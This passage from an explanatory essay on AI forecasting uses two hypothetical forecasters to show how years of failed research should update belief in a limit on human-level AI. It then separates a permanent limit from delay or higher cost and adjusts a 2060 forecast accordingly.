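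How much a failure counts depends on how surprising it would be without a limit. Suppose researchers work hard on the very task where Omar expects a limit and, if there is none, have a 20% chance of success each year. One year of failure should raise his estimate only from 0.16 to 0.19. But without a limit, ten failures in a row would have a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so after ten years his estimate should be

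0.16 / (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.11) ≈ 0.63.

Ruth's probability would rise from 0.006 to about 0.05, so she would still expect someone to succeed eventually. Even a plateau this long wouldn't show whether the missing ingredient was a soul, new physics or something nobody had thought of.

### Never, later, and at greater cost

If the ingredient exists, a permanent limit is only one of the possible consequences. The two forecasters' figures also give probabilities for the others:

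| Situation | Effect on human-level AI | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ingredient that people need | None | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| People need it, but another method does as well | Possibly greater cost | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| The task requires it, but engineers can build it | Later | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| The task requires it, and nobody can build it | Never | 0.006 | 0.16 |

Forecasts often don't separate a permanent limit on AI from a delay or a high cost. In a forecast that stops at 2100, a delay until 2150 looks the same as a permanent limit. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a system that did everything as well as people, but at ten times their cost, would not be AGI despite its human-level performance. Its cost might fall later, but a permanent limit would remain however cheap computers became.

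Suppose both forecasters would give human-level AI a 70% chance by 2060 if nothing about the brain stood in the way, that building the ingredient would take until after 2060, and that other methods would cause no delay. Ruth should multiply 0.70 by 0.988, for a forecast of about 69%, and Omar should multiply it by 0.80, for 56%. Neither should adjust a figure that already allows for a limit, as the survey answers may.

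The adjustment applies only to AI that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. Omar's 0.16 is the chance that machines will never be able to do at least one of those tasks. If that task is rare, a forecast of how many jobs machines will be able to do by 2060 might hardly change.
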